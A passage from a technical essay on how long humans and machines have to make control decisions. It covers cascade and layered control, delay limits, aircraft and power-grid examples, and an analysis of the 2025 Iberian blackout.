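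The best level of automation also depends on what the designer wants to improve. Inagaki describes a simulation of an emergency procedure for a nuclear reactor with a ruptured steam-generator tube. The work took the least time when operators had a limited time to veto the computer's action (level 6), but their mental load was lowest when the computer acted and then told them (level 7).

Automation also changes the human response times used in the calculation. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis which found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at taking over when the automation failed. Response times measured while people do a job by hand may therefore underestimate how long the same people take to respond once they only supervise it. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a fellow researcher that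 models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems, and they want more research on the problems designers face in working plants.

### Buying decision time

Designers determine much of the window's length. They can lengthen it by detecting trouble earlier, keeping a larger margin from danger, or slowing the process down, though each of these involves a tradeoff.

Earlier detection gives airline pilots much more time to respond to a collision warning than car drivers have. Inagaki describes a system that compares an aircraft's path with a stored terrain map of the world. It gives a first alert 40 to 60 seconds before a possible collision with the ground and a stronger one 20 to 30 seconds before, while a car's collision warning may come only a few seconds ahead. Earlier detection requires more equipment and can cause more false alarms, because predictions further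 ahead are usually less certain. The longer window and the additional false alarms both favour leaving the decision to a person, at least until the false alarms make that person less attentive.

Drivers can increase their margin by leaving a longer gap. If two cars brake equally hard, the second driver must start braking within roughly the time gap between them to avoid a collision. A motorway lane can carry 1,800 cars an hour at two-second intervals. Giving every driver five more seconds would cut that to about 510, which few road authorities would accept.

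Slowing a process works in a similar way. A tank with room for another 1,000 litres, filling at 100 litres a minute, overflows in ten minutes. If detection and action take two minutes, the operator has eight minutes to decide. Halving the flow more than doubles the decision time, to 18 minutes, but also halves the plant's output while the tank is filling. A tank with twice the spare room would also give the operator 18 minutes, without reducing output, for the cost of some extra steel.

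The loss formula gives the value of extra time. Suppose again that one factory alarm in five is real, and compare only the operator and the immediate stop. The immediate stop is better with a five-second window, at a loss of 4.0 per alarm, but the operator is better with a 15-second window, at a loss of less than 0.1. The ten extra seconds are therefore worth about 3.9 per alarm, or $390,000 a year if there are 100 alarms. They are worth only about 1.3 per alarm if the factory already uses the delayed stop. Analysts can use the same method for much larger systems, for example to estimate the value of another 30 seconds of decision time in missile defence.

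Scerri and colleagues built the same tradeoff into their office agents, which could postpone a meeting to give a user longer to answer. In their experiments, an agent left more decisions to people when the penalty for changing the schedule was moderate. It acted more independently when the penalty was very high, presumably because waiting was then hard to justify, but also when the penalty was very low.

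A machine can also use extra time to take a second reading before it acts, as the steam plant's delayed shutdown did and as implanted defibrillators did in a trial of delayed shocks. If the second reading removes most false activations, a longer window may strengthen the case for the machine, but because of its accuracy rather than its speed.

### When the numbers are uncertain

One objection is that nobody knows these numbers. There are few records of rare events and none of disasters that have never happened. Inagaki quotes Sheridan's complaint that the data for comparing people with machines are "mostly unavailable". How bad an outcome would be is also a matter of judgement. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) notes that a system's designers and its operators may value the same outcome differently.

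The objection is right about precise answers, but many decisions don't need one. The break-even share depends only on the chance of being late and on how many times worse a missed event is than a false activation, so the absolute costs drop out. An engineer can then try a range of values and see whether the conclusion changes, which is called sensitivity analysis. With the same operator as before, and the original assumptions about errors, the break-even shares are:

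| Decision window | Person late | Miss 20 times as costly | Miss 200 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 92% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 5 s | 33% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 15 s | 0.4% | 92% | 55% |
| 30 s | 0.003% | 99.9% | 99% |

Suppose the engineer knows only that between 10% and 50% of alarms are real. At either cost ratio, the immediate stop is the better choice with a two-second window, and the operator is the better choice with 15 or 30 seconds. The choice is in doubt only with a five-second window, and only if the lower cost ratio applies and few alarms are real, so better data would be worth collecting for that case.

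The calculation can also show how much worse a missed event must be than a false activation for an immediate stop to be the better choice. If only 1% of alarms are real and the window is five seconds, it must be about 300 times as bad. People who can't put a number on either outcome may still be able to judge whether that ratio is plausible, and if they disagree, they know the disagreement is about the ratio.

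Sensitivity analysis tests only the possibilities someone thinks to include, and a smooth curve leaves out the chance that the operator is absent. If nobody is at the controls one time in a hundred, the break-even share drops from 99% to 33%, given a 30-second window and a miss weighted 200 times as heavily. An automatic stop after 30 seconds without an answer would cover those cases and leave the decision to the operator the other 99 times.

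## Fast and slow layers of control, from milliseconds to days

The factory machine had one loop and one deadline. A power grid or an aircraft has many loops, which engineers arrange in layers, each much slower than the one below it. Because of this timescale separation, a person who is far too slow for the bottom layer may have plenty of time to direct it from a higher one.

*Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) finds the same pattern in robots, the internet, human movement and bacteria. One of its examples is the Apollo missions, where a guidance layer planned the route and a control layer applied the forces that kept the craft steady and on course. Planning a route takes a lot of computing because it means looking far ahead, while keeping a craft steady takes corrections many times a second, which leaves time only for simple formulas. A single controller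 doing both jobs would have to be both sophisticated and very fast.

Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, notes that academics often propose a single large optimising controller, while engineers split essentially all large real systems into layers. A single controller could do better in theory, but it requires building and maintaining a detailed model of the whole process. Each layer can use its own rough model, and the result is usually good enough.

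### Cascade control

A control layer directs the layer below by giving it a setpoint, or target value. The simplest arrangement is cascade control, in which the output of an outer loop is the setpoint of an inner one. In a tank heated by steam, for example, the outer controller compares the tank's temperature with its target and calculates a target steam flow. The inner controller measures the actual flow and adjusts the valve until it matches that target. If the steam pressure drops, the inner loop opens the valve further within seconds, before the tank has time to cool. It also compensates for a worn valve that lets through less steam than it should.

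The outer loop has to be slower than the inner loop, or it will change the setpoint before the inner loop has reached the previous one. Skogestad recommends making the outer loop's time constant at least 4 times the inner loop's, and preferably 10 times. A time constant is roughly how long a loop takes to complete 63% of a change. After four time constants, a simple loop has completed 98% of the change, so the inner loop has practically finished by the time the outer loop changes the setpoint again.

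A little algebra gives the same number. If τ₁ is the time constant of the outer loop and τ₂ that of the inner, and both loops are simple ones, the solutions for s in this equation describe how a disturbance dies away:

τ₁τ₂s² + τ₁s + 1 = 0

It fades smoothly if the solutions are real and oscillates if they are complex. By the quadratic formula, they are real only if τ₁² is at least 4τ₁τ₂, or equivalently, if τ₁/τ₂ is at least 4.

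Other sources give similar figures. *Five Rules*, a sheet of advice on tuning controllers, recommends separating the loops' speeds by a factor of five to keep them from "fighting among themselves". Simulations in *Consideration of Control-Loop Interaction in Transient Stability of Grid-Following Inverters* (2026) showed that engineers could analyse an inverter's loops separately with good accuracy when the loops differed in speed by a factor of seven or eight.

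A ratio of ten is preferable because loops change speed as equipment ages or conditions vary. If the valve loses half its effect, the inner loop takes twice as long to respond. A ratio of five then falls to 2.5, within the range where Skogestad warns of resonance (about three or less), while a ratio of ten falls only to five.

A large ratio between layers also means that fewer layers fit in the available time. Suppose the fastest loop in a plant takes one second and the slowest must respond within 20 seconds. A ratio of ten allows two layers, at 1 and 10 seconds, while a ratio of four allows three, at 1, 4 and 16 seconds.

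### Why a slow layer can ignore a fast one

The mathematics behind layering is called singular perturbation. It starts with a pair of equations:

dx/dt = f(x, z)

ε dz/dt = g(x, z)

Here x is the slow variable, such as the tank temperature, z is the fast one, such as the steam flow, and the small number ε is the ratio of the fast timescale to the slow one. Dividing the second equation by ε shows that z changes very quickly unless g is close to zero, so z quickly approaches the value that makes g zero and stays near it while x drifts. An engineer designing the outer loop can solve g(x, z) = 0 for z, substitute the result into the first equation, and treat the flow as always equal to its setpoint. An engineer designing the inner loop can treat the temperature as constant because it hardly changes while the valve adjusts. Skogestad's factors of 4 to 10 correspond to ε values of 0.25 to 0.1.

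This works only if the fast variable settles. *On the Dynamics of Control* (2025) points out that even if each loop is stable on its own, the combined system is guaranteed to be stable only if ε is below a certain threshold. When both conditions hold, a person can choose the tank's temperature without thinking about the valve.

### How delay limits control

A controller with a delay acts on old information. If a deviation swings back and forth f times a second and the correction arrives τ seconds late, the correction lags the swing by 360 × f × τ degrees, which engineers call phase lag. With a delay of a quarter of a second, the lag is 9 degrees for a ten-second cycle and 90 degrees for a one-second cycle. For a half-second cycle it is 180 degrees, so a push meant to oppose the movement reinforces it. A slow controller therefore should not try to correct fast swings.

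That is acceptable if the fast swings die out by themselves. In an unstable system they don't. Suppose that a small deviation, left alone, grows in proportion to eᵖᵗ, so that it doubles every 0.69/p seconds, and that a controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation it measured τ seconds ago. For a swing of angular frequency ω (2π times f), the phase left before the correction starts to do harm is:

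arctan(ω/p) − ωτ

The first term is the room that the system allows, and the second is the lag from the delay. Control is possible only if the difference is positive at some frequency. As ω increases from zero, the first term rises with a slope of 1/p and then flattens out, while the second rises with a constant slope of τ. If τ is 1/p or more, the lag is therefore always the larger of the two. This controller can hold the system only if:

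pτ < 1

The controller has little margin for error near the limit. At the best frequency, its phase margin is about 1 degree when pτ is 0.9, 16 degrees at 0.5, and 54 degrees at 0.1. Åström's *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020) uses the rule that pτ should be below 0.33, which leaves at least 28 degrees here.

A better controller, such as one that also responds to how fast the deviation is growing, can move the limit but can't remove it. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove that any controller amplifies measurement errors, in the worst case, by a factor of at least e^(pτ), which is also the factor by which a deviation grows during the delay. When pτ is 1, a reading that is wrong by a millimetre can move the system by at least 2.7 millimetres.

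### Balancing a rod

Anyone can test this with a stick on an open palm. A short stick is harder to balance than a long one because it falls faster. For a uniform rod and a controller that responds to both its angle and its speed, Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, give the shortest length that can be balanced as:

L = ¾gτ²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. They tested 27 people, whose average delay was 270 milliseconds when they had to rescue a virtual stick that had vanished from the screen for half a second. With that delay, the formula gives a shortest rod of 54 centimetres.

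The participants used a computer mouse, and the equipment added another 122 milliseconds of delay, which raises the theoretical minimum stick length to 1.13 metres. The researchers then added delays of up to 300 milliseconds. Everyone needed a longer stick than the formula gives, which the researchers attribute to errors in judging the stick's movement and in moving the hand. But for 21 of the 27 participants, the shortest length increased roughly with the square of the delay, as the theory predicts.

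Åström's stricter rule gives a minimum stick length of about half a metre for people, assuming a human lag of only 70 milliseconds. With the 270 milliseconds that Kovacs and colleagues measured, the rule would require a stick of more than six metres, yet people can balance a metre-long one. The rule is therefore best read as a safety margin for designers, not as the limit of what is possible. Under the same rule, a camera that takes 50 pictures a second could keep a pendulum of only four centimetres upright.

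### The X-29

Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, the published version of a 1989 lecture, applies this reasoning to the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers placed the point where lift acts ahead of the centre of gravity, which makes an aircraft more efficient but also unstable. If the nose rises a little, the extra lift pushes it up further. They wanted only modest instability at supersonic speeds, but the point where lift acts moves forward at lower speeds, which made the aircraft much less stable.

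At worst, the growth rate p was about 6 per second, so a deviation doubled every 0.12 seconds. Stein compares flying the aircraft by hand to balancing a one-foot stick. In the 0.23 seconds a person takes to press a button, a deviation would have quadrupled. The flight computers read their sensors 80 times a second, so a deviation grew by only about 8% between readings.

Even the computers had little margin. Because the fuselage bent and the computers' sampling rate was limited, they could control the aircraft reliably only up to about 40 radians per second. That is less than seven times p, and Stein's rule of thumb is at least ten times p. Military specifications called for a phase margin of 45 degrees, which several design teams tried to reach with sophisticated methods. A simple calculation would have shown that it was impossible. Stein calculates a maximum of about 35 degrees and Åström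 36, and Åström thinks the calculation could have saved millions of dollars. The X-29 flew with a special exemption from the phase margin requirement.

Pilots still chose where to point the X-29, while its computers moved the control surfaces and kept it stable. Nobody could have done the computers' part by hand for long, but that deadline was a result of the aircraft's unstable design. A stable aircraft would have given the pilot more time and depended less on its computers, but it would have performed somewhat less well. On an aircraft like this, Stein writes, "if the controller fails, you eject or you die", so the X-29 carried three digital channels and three analogue backups.

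### Frequency control on a power grid

A power grid has one of the clearest sets of control layers. In Europe the current alternates at close to 50 hertz, and the frequency shows whether supply matches demand. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators at first supply the missing energy from their own rotation, so they slow down and the frequency drops. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next.

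The generators' inertia acts immediately, with no decision by anyone. A simplified form of the standard equation for a generator gives the rate at which the frequency falls:

rate of fall = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the lost power, and S the capacity of the generators still running. H is the number of seconds for which their stored energy of motion could supply their full output. Suppose a grid with 25 gigawatts of generators and an H of 5 seconds loses 1 gigawatt. The frequency falls by 0.2 hertz per second. If nothing else responded, it would reach 49 hertz, where European grids start cutting off customers to save the rest, in five seconds. With half the inertia it would take two and a half.

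Primary control stops the fall within seconds. A governor on each participating generator measures the frequency locally and increases power in proportion to the drop, without waiting for a message. If the governors together add 2.5 gigawatts per hertz, the frequency settles 0.4 hertz low, at 49.6 hertz. Primary control can't fully restore the frequency, because the governors would withdraw the extra power as it recovered.

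Secondary control restores the grid's frequency over tens of seconds to minutes. A central computer raises the power setpoints of selected generators until the frequency is back to normal and the flows between neighbouring regions match the agreed levels. The governors are then free to respond to the next failure. Every few minutes, dispatch recalculates how to meet demand more cheaply and restores the reserves that the faster layers have used. Scheduling determines hours or days ahead which power stations will run. Protective relays, which disconnect faults within a fraction of a second, work separately from these layers.

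| Layer | Typical time | What acts | What people set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Immediate | Spinning generators | How much inertia is online |
| Primary control | Seconds | Governors and some inverters | Extra power per hertz of drop |
| Secondary control | Tens of seconds to minutes | Central computer | Target frequency and flows between regions |
| Dispatch | Minutes | Software and control-room operators | Reserves, line limits, corrections |
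| Scheduling | Hours to days | Markets and planners | Which power stations run |

Control-room operators act mainly at dispatch, where they have minutes to understand a situation. They influence the faster layers through values that they and the engineers have set in advance. Even a tiny change in a setpoint can be useful. Dall'Anese and colleagues mention a European target of 49.99 hertz, which let clocks that count the cycles of the current make up for accumulated drift. Such a clock loses about 17 seconds a day at that frequency, so operators can correct millions of clocks without adjusting a generator themselves.

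Chemical plants have a similar division. According to Skogestad, people often make the decisions above the basic control layer, and most plants have no separate optimisation software. A well-chosen setpoint also needs revising less often. Skogestad's example is a marathon runner, who does better to aim for a steady heart rate than a steady speed, because the best heart rate stays much the same even when hills change the best speed.

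### Which machines can run at each layer

Matni and colleagues describe the calculations in the fastest layer as "simple, fast, and rigid", although engineers may have used a lot of computing to design them. Fixed logic fits that description, and so does a small neural network, which takes a long time to train but very little time to run. In 2022, Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used one to control the magnets of an experimental fusion reactor 10,000 times a second.

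Large models are far slower, so some robot makers have built layers of their own. Helix, which the American company Figure introduced in February 2025, pairs a model of 7 billion parameters with one of 80 million. The large model interprets camera images and spoken instructions seven to nine times a second, and the small one moves the robot's upper body 200 times a second. In January 2026 Figure added a still smaller network that controls balance and movement 1,000 times a second. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, also from 2025, runs a large model 10 times a second and a faster part 120 times a second. In both systems, each layer runs between 5 and nearly 30 times as fast as the next slower one, which meets or exceeds the rule for cascade control.

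A model's command rate can overstate how quickly it reacts. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics sent 50 commands a second but took about a quarter of a second to turn a new camera image into new commands. It sent commands in batches, so if something unexpected happened, the robot briefly kept following the old batch.

The rod formula illustrates these differences. We treat the times below as the whole delay, which underestimates the machines' delays because sensors and motors add more.

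| Controller | Time | Shortest rod |
|---|---|---|
| Helix, balance network | 1 ms | under 0.01 mm |
| Helix, fast network | 5 ms | 0.2 mm |
| X-29 flight computer | 12.5 ms | 1 mm |
| Helix, large model | 110–140 ms | 9–15 cm |
| Gemini Robotics | 250 ms | 46 cm |
| Person | 270 ms | 54 cm |
| Fastest type of AI agent in Zhan and colleagues' robot tests | 12 s | about 1 km |

General-purpose AI models, the kind whose judgement people dispute most, are currently mostly too slow for control loops with deadlines well below a tenth of a second. Developers can make a large model faster by having it answer without reasoning first, but then it loses much of what makes it useful. Faster chips may let these models meet shorter deadlines, but they would have to make the agent in the last row about a thousand times faster to match an X-29 flight computer.

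But a model can control what a fast loop does without running in it. If Helix's large model mistakes a person's hand for a cup, the fast network may reach precisely for the hand. An operator can read a temperature setpoint and reject it, but Helix's large model sends the fast network a list of numbers with no obvious meaning to a person. A large model can also influence a fast loop in advance, by writing its code or helping to train its network. People then have time to test the result before anyone uses it, though they may skip the testing.

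The conclusion also doesn't cover loops that allow between a few seconds and a few minutes for a decision. Drivers take seven seconds or more to work out where the cars around them are, and an AI model may answer a comparable question in two or three. Speed can therefore be a reason to prefer the model in these loops. We should worry most about a model's judgement in these middle layers, because it is quick enough to take part and a person may be too slow to check it.

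### When layers interfere with each other

Layering fails when the loops' speeds are too close. The response of the simple cascade above overshoots its target by about 16% if the two loops are equally fast. If the outer loop is four times faster than the inner one, it overshoots by 44%. Real loops usually do worse because they also contain delays.

The speeds of the fast and slow layers can converge suddenly. In February 1989 a prototype of the Saab Gripen, an unstable Swedish fighter, crashed on landing. According to the reports Stein cites, the control laws became unstable because of the limit on how fast the control surfaces could move. Small commands cause no trouble, but the surfaces take longer to carry out a large one, so the inner loop slows down when the pilot is asking for the most. In Stein's simulation of the X-29, slightly larger commands turned a stable response into a runaway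 one. He recommends limiting the commands an operator can give.

Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries are bringing the layers of power grid control closer together because they connect through inverters, which respond much faster than a steam turbine. Dall'Anese and colleagues report that operators have kept inverters out of the slower layers, partly because they often don't know how the inverters will behave. Some researchers want to use the inverters' speed by merging functions that now belong to separate layers. Dall'Anese and colleagues think this can be safe, but only if engineers' models include the fast physical effects they could previously leave out.

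Data centres also cause trouble, because their demand can change quickly and unpredictably. Suppose secondary control has 500 megawatts in reserve and dispatch restores it every five minutes. If demand rises by 50 megawatts a minute, half the reserve is left when dispatch next runs. If a group of data centres adds 200 megawatts a minute, the reserve is gone after two and a half minutes. The operators must then find more power at a pace set by the data centres, although their layer was designed to give them time to think. Someone who has to answer an AI agent's permission requests every few seconds has a similar problem.

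## Power grid faults and cascading blackouts

A short circuit leaves only a fraction of a second to respond, whereas a control-room operator short of reserves has minutes to find more. When lightning strikes a high-voltage line or a tree touches it, current flows to the ground through an arc, often at ten or more times its normal level. Heating grows with the square of the current, so ten times the current heats the conductors a hundred times as fast. Nearby voltage also collapses, and power stations close to the fault can no longer deliver their output.

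### Clearing a short circuit

Protective relays at both ends of the line continuously measure its voltage and current. A common type, the distance relay, divides the voltage by the current to get the impedance, which is roughly proportional to the length of line between the relay and the fault. A low enough impedance means that the fault is on this line. A modern relay needs about one cycle of the alternating current, or 20 milliseconds at Europe's 50 hertz, to determine this.

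The relay then sends a signal to a circuit breaker, whose contacts spring apart. Current continues to flow through an arc between them until it next passes through zero, as it does twice in every cycle, and at one of those moments the breaker extinguishes the arc. Breakers occasionally stick, so there are at least two further lines of defence. Typical times on a high-voltage grid are:

| What happens | Cycles after the fault | Milliseconds |
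|---|---|---|
| Relay detects the fault | 1 | 20 |
| Breaker interrupts the current | 3–4 | 60–80 |
| If that breaker sticks, the breakers around it open | 10–12 | 200–240 |
| If the local protection fails, relays at the next substation act | 20–25 | 400–500 |

Engineers give the backup relays a delay long enough for the first breaker to finish, plus a margin. Without the delay, every fault would disconnect healthy lines along with the damaged one. Even a loop that lasts a few hundredths of a second therefore involves a tradeoff between acting too late and activating falsely. Engineers make this tradeoff months in advance, when they choose the settings, and revise it after studying recordings of real faults.

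### Critical clearing time

During a fault, the turbine of a nearby generator keeps driving the rotor while the grid takes no power from it, so the rotor speeds up and moves ahead of those in other generators. If the fault lasts too long, the rotor gets too far ahead to return, and the generator has to disconnect. The longest a fault can last without causing this is the critical clearing time.

The swing equation describes the rotor's movement:

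(2H/ω₀) × d²δ/dt² = Pm − Pe

Here δ is the angle by which the rotor leads the grid, and ω₀ is the normal speed, 2π × 50 or 314 radians per second. H is the inertia constant from the frequency calculation above, Pm is the mechanical power from the turbine, and Pe is the electrical power going out. Take a generator with H = 4 seconds and Pm = 0.8, where 1 is its full rating. In normal operation Pe = 1.8 sin δ, so the most it could ever send is 1.8. Before the fault the two powers balance:

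0.8 = 1.8 sin δ₀, so δ₀ = 26.4° (0.461 radians)

During the fault Pe is zero, and the rotor accelerates steadily:

δ = δ₀ + ω₀ × Pm × t² / (4H)

Once the breaker clears the fault, the generator sends out more power than it receives, which slows the rotor. This braking works only up to 153.6°, which is 180° minus δ₀. Beyond that angle Pe is again smaller than Pm, and the rotor speeds away. The equal-area criterion follows from conservation of energy. On a graph of power against angle, the area that represents energy gained during the fault must not exceed the area that represents the braking available before 153.6°. If the fault ends at angle δc, the limit is where the two are equal:

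0.8 × (δc − 0.461) = ∫ (1.8 sin δ − 0.8) dδ, from δc to 2.681 radians

Solving this gives cos δc = 0.091, so δc is 84.8°, or 1.480 radians. Putting that angle into the equation for the fault gives the time:

t = √(4 × 4 × (1.480 − 0.461) / (314 × 0.8)) ≈ 0.25 seconds

The critical clearing time is nearly 13 cycles. A breaker that clears the fault in 80 milliseconds is well within that limit, and backup protection for a stuck breaker acts just in time. Relays at the next substation would act too late to keep this generator synchronized. The calculation slightly overstates the time available because it assumes that the grid is as strong after the fault as before it. If disconnecting the line lowers the peak transfer from 1.8 to 1.4, the critical clearing time falls to 0.22 seconds.

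After 20 milliseconds for detection and 60 for the breaker, a person would have about 175 milliseconds to decide, less than even the average simple reaction time of 231. A heavier rotor would allow more time, but the critical clearing time grows only with the square root of the inertia constant, H. Extending it to one second would take an H of about 62 seconds, and large generators have between about 2 and 10. Running the generator at half its output would extend the critical clearing time to 0.47 seconds, enough for a prepared person to press a button but not to check whether the alarm is real.

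No opponent, rival or manager sets this deadline, and no plausible redesign of the grid would allow time for human approval. Planners work with similar timescales. *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (Rouco, 2026) cites a Spanish rule that the system must withstand the loss of 3,000 megawatts of generation after a 250-millisecond short circuit.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

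The blackout that Rouco describes cut power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal. It began without a short circuit, and *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, reports no single event of the kind that usually starts a major incident. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts. Their *Expert Panel Final Report*, published on 20 March 2026, calls the blackout the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

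Voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing any work. Voltage rises where equipment produces more reactive power than other equipment absorbs. A power line does both. Its capacitance produces a nearly constant amount, while its inductance absorbs an amount proportional to the square of the current (Bialek, 2026). If the current halves, the line absorbs only a quarter as much, so lightly loaded lines raise the voltage.

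Spain's solar and wind plants made this worse because they ran at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. If a plant absorbs 20 units of reactive power for every 100 megawatts, cutting its output from 300 megawatts to 100 reduces its absorption from 60 units to 20, even if the voltage is rising and the grid needs it to absorb more.

In the minute after 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Another 208 megawatts of smaller wind and solar generation ramped down or disconnected for unknown reasons. Demand on the local networks rose by about 317 megawatts, partly because rooftop solar panels switched off automatically. Voltage rose because the lines were carrying less power and the plants were absorbing less reactive power.

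| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise quickly |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces trip, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
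| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the system collapses |

Each trip removed a plant that had been absorbing reactive power and reduced the load on the lines that had carried its output, so the voltage rose further and more plants tripped. The second large trip came 19 seconds after the first, and the third came only about a second later.

As the frequency fell, automatic systems in both countries disconnected customers as intended. They acted fast enough but did not stop the collapse, because they were designed for a shortage of generation and the problem was excess voltage. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, notes that disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further, because the lines then carry less power. More inertia would not have helped much either. Power Magazine reports that in the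 panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal still lost synchronism with the rest of Europe even with more inertia in the system.

### Reactors that people switched by hand

Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power when connected. At 12:32, about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was connected. ENTSO-E's panel found that operators could not connect the rest in time because switching each reactor manually took too long.

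Operators had 78 seconds between the start of the fast voltage rise and the third group of trips, but they could use all of that time only if they recognized at once that this rise was different. Red Eléctrica describes voltages as within limits at 12:30, though still increasing. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that even when the transformer near Granada tripped, the voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts, below the usual European ceiling of 420 and far below the 435 that Spain allowed. EPRI explains that fast changes on the 400-kilovolt side can cause overvoltage on the 220-kilovolt side, where many renewable plants connect. An operator who took the Granada trip as the first clear warning had about 20 seconds to understand what was happening, choose reactors and connect them.

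Towards the end, the voltage changed even faster, reaching 70 kilovolts a minute by Rouco's measure. At that rate, it would rise from 420 to 435 kilovolts in 13 seconds.

A machine could have met this deadline with a simple fixed rule that connects the reactor when the voltage stays above a threshold for a few seconds. EPRI reports that the French grid operator, RTE, already switches about half of its comparable equipment automatically. In Sweden in 2022, automatic schemes switched 35 such devices during a seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse.

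The threshold and the delay would both need to be set carefully. A switch set to act at 420 kilovolts would have done nothing near Granada before the first trip, though it might have had time to act before the second. A switch without a delay could have done harm earlier that day, when the voltage was swinging every few seconds, because it might have connected and disconnected the reactor with each swing.

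Power Magazine lists automatic control of reactors among the panel's recommendations. Enlit, an energy trade publication, reports the recommendation more cautiously, saying that operators should analyse the approaches in detail and consider a common European one where appropriate. Red Eléctrica (2025) argues that its reactors worked correctly and could never have made up for power stations that failed to regulate voltage as the rules required. A reactor can only be switched on or off, so it cannot adjust continuously as a generator can. The objection is partly fair, and the panel also found that several conventional power stations had contributed less than they should. But the panel's simulations show that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and some of that reserve was available but unused because it could not be switched quickly enough.

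### Generators that disconnected too soon

Some power plants also disconnected too early. Overvoltage can destroy a transformer or an inverter, so every plant has a relay that disconnects it when the voltage gets too high. The panel found that some plants had thresholds below the voltages the rules required the plants to withstand. Others tripped instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass.

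These were false activations for the grid, but a plant's owner may still prefer a sensitive relay, because an unnecessary trip costs a few hours of sales and a burnt-out transformer costs far more. In the break-even formula for the factory machine, the owner's F is small. For the grid, F also includes the risk of setting off the next trip, which no owner pays for. The rules exist to make owners account for that risk.

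Spain's rules allowed the grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Even plants that followed the rules could therefore have little margin between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which they could disconnect, and some had none.

It is uncertain how much of the cascade came from wrong settings. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) quotes the panel's complaint that the owners of some plants had no recordings of the fault, so nobody could establish why those plants tripped. The panel also struggled to order events because not all the clocks agreed closely enough. Investigators of very fast loops often depend on such recordings because no witness can reconstruct events that unfold within a second.

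Correcting the relays alone would not have been enough. A delay keeps a plant from disconnecting during a brief spike, but this rise continued, and equipment can tolerate overvoltage only for a limited time. The delay would have helped mainly by giving equipment such as a reactor time to connect and bring the voltage down, so the two repairs work best together.

### Half an hour of oscillations

Before the last 90 seconds, the operators had half an hour to think and act. From 12:03 to 12:08, and again from 12:19 to 12:22, power and voltage across the Iberian grid swung back and forth. Each swing took about 1.6 seconds in the first episode and about five in the second. Operators can't cancel such swings one at a time by hand, but they can change the conditions that let them persist.

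Red Eléctrica's staff followed a protocol they had agreed with their French counterparts. They connected extra lines, cut exports to France and Portugal, and changed the operating mode of the direct-current link to France. They also disconnected some reactors because the oscillations had lowered the voltage. The oscillations died down, but each of these measures also tended to raise the voltage, which then rose. The staff began reconnecting reactors at 12:22 and were still doing so when the blackout began.

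They also decided to start another gas-fired power station in the south, which could have regulated the voltage. The quickest suitable one needed an hour and a half to start, so they expected it at 14:00, but the grid collapsed at 12:33. People made the decision fast enough, but the station could not have started in time even if a computer had made it.

EPRI criticizes how the control room used its half hour. It counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and twice changed a voltage setting on the direct-current link, which is one action every 25 seconds on average. Operators normally pause between actions to see the effect of each one. The software that checks whether the grid could survive another failure typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so its results would have been out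 of date. EPRI could not establish which tools the Spanish control room had or what they showed.

In Rouco's simulations, the southern grid could lose about 1,270 megawatts of generation before the voltage became uncontrollable. Reversing the previous half hour's line and reactor switching raised that limit to about 2,960 megawatts, more than the 2,500 megawatts that Spain lost before the collapse. But the operators had connected those lines to stop a dangerous oscillation, and the simulations don't show how it would have developed if they hadn't.

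The utilities Endesa and Iberdrola, which own power stations in Spain, paid for both Rouco's study and EPRI's, and they have an interest in findings that blame the grid operator. Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, has the opposite interest. Red Eléctrica (2026) reads the panel's report as confirming that the company did not fail, but the panel declined to assign liability.

An even slower decision, how many power stations to run, may have mattered more. On the evening of 27 April, a power station in Andalusia that was due to run the next day became unavailable. Another replaced it overnight, and in the morning, after security checks, Red Eléctrica concluded that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day. By 12:30 only 11 thermal units were running in Spain, fewer than on any other day that year. Rouco calculates that the five gas-fired units that ran in Andalusia two days later would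 have raised the margin to about 2,760 megawatts, nearly as much as undoing all the switching would have. The people who made the decision had hours to deliberate, and more time might not have changed it, since they assumed that the stations already running would regulate the voltage properly.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, operators in Ohio had over an hour to prevent a blackout but did not know they needed to act. At 14:14 the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, a local utility, stopped working without warning. Three of the company's high-voltage lines then sagged into trees and tripped at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. Neighbouring companies called about the symptoms, but FirstEnergy's staff trusted their screens, which showed nothing wrong.

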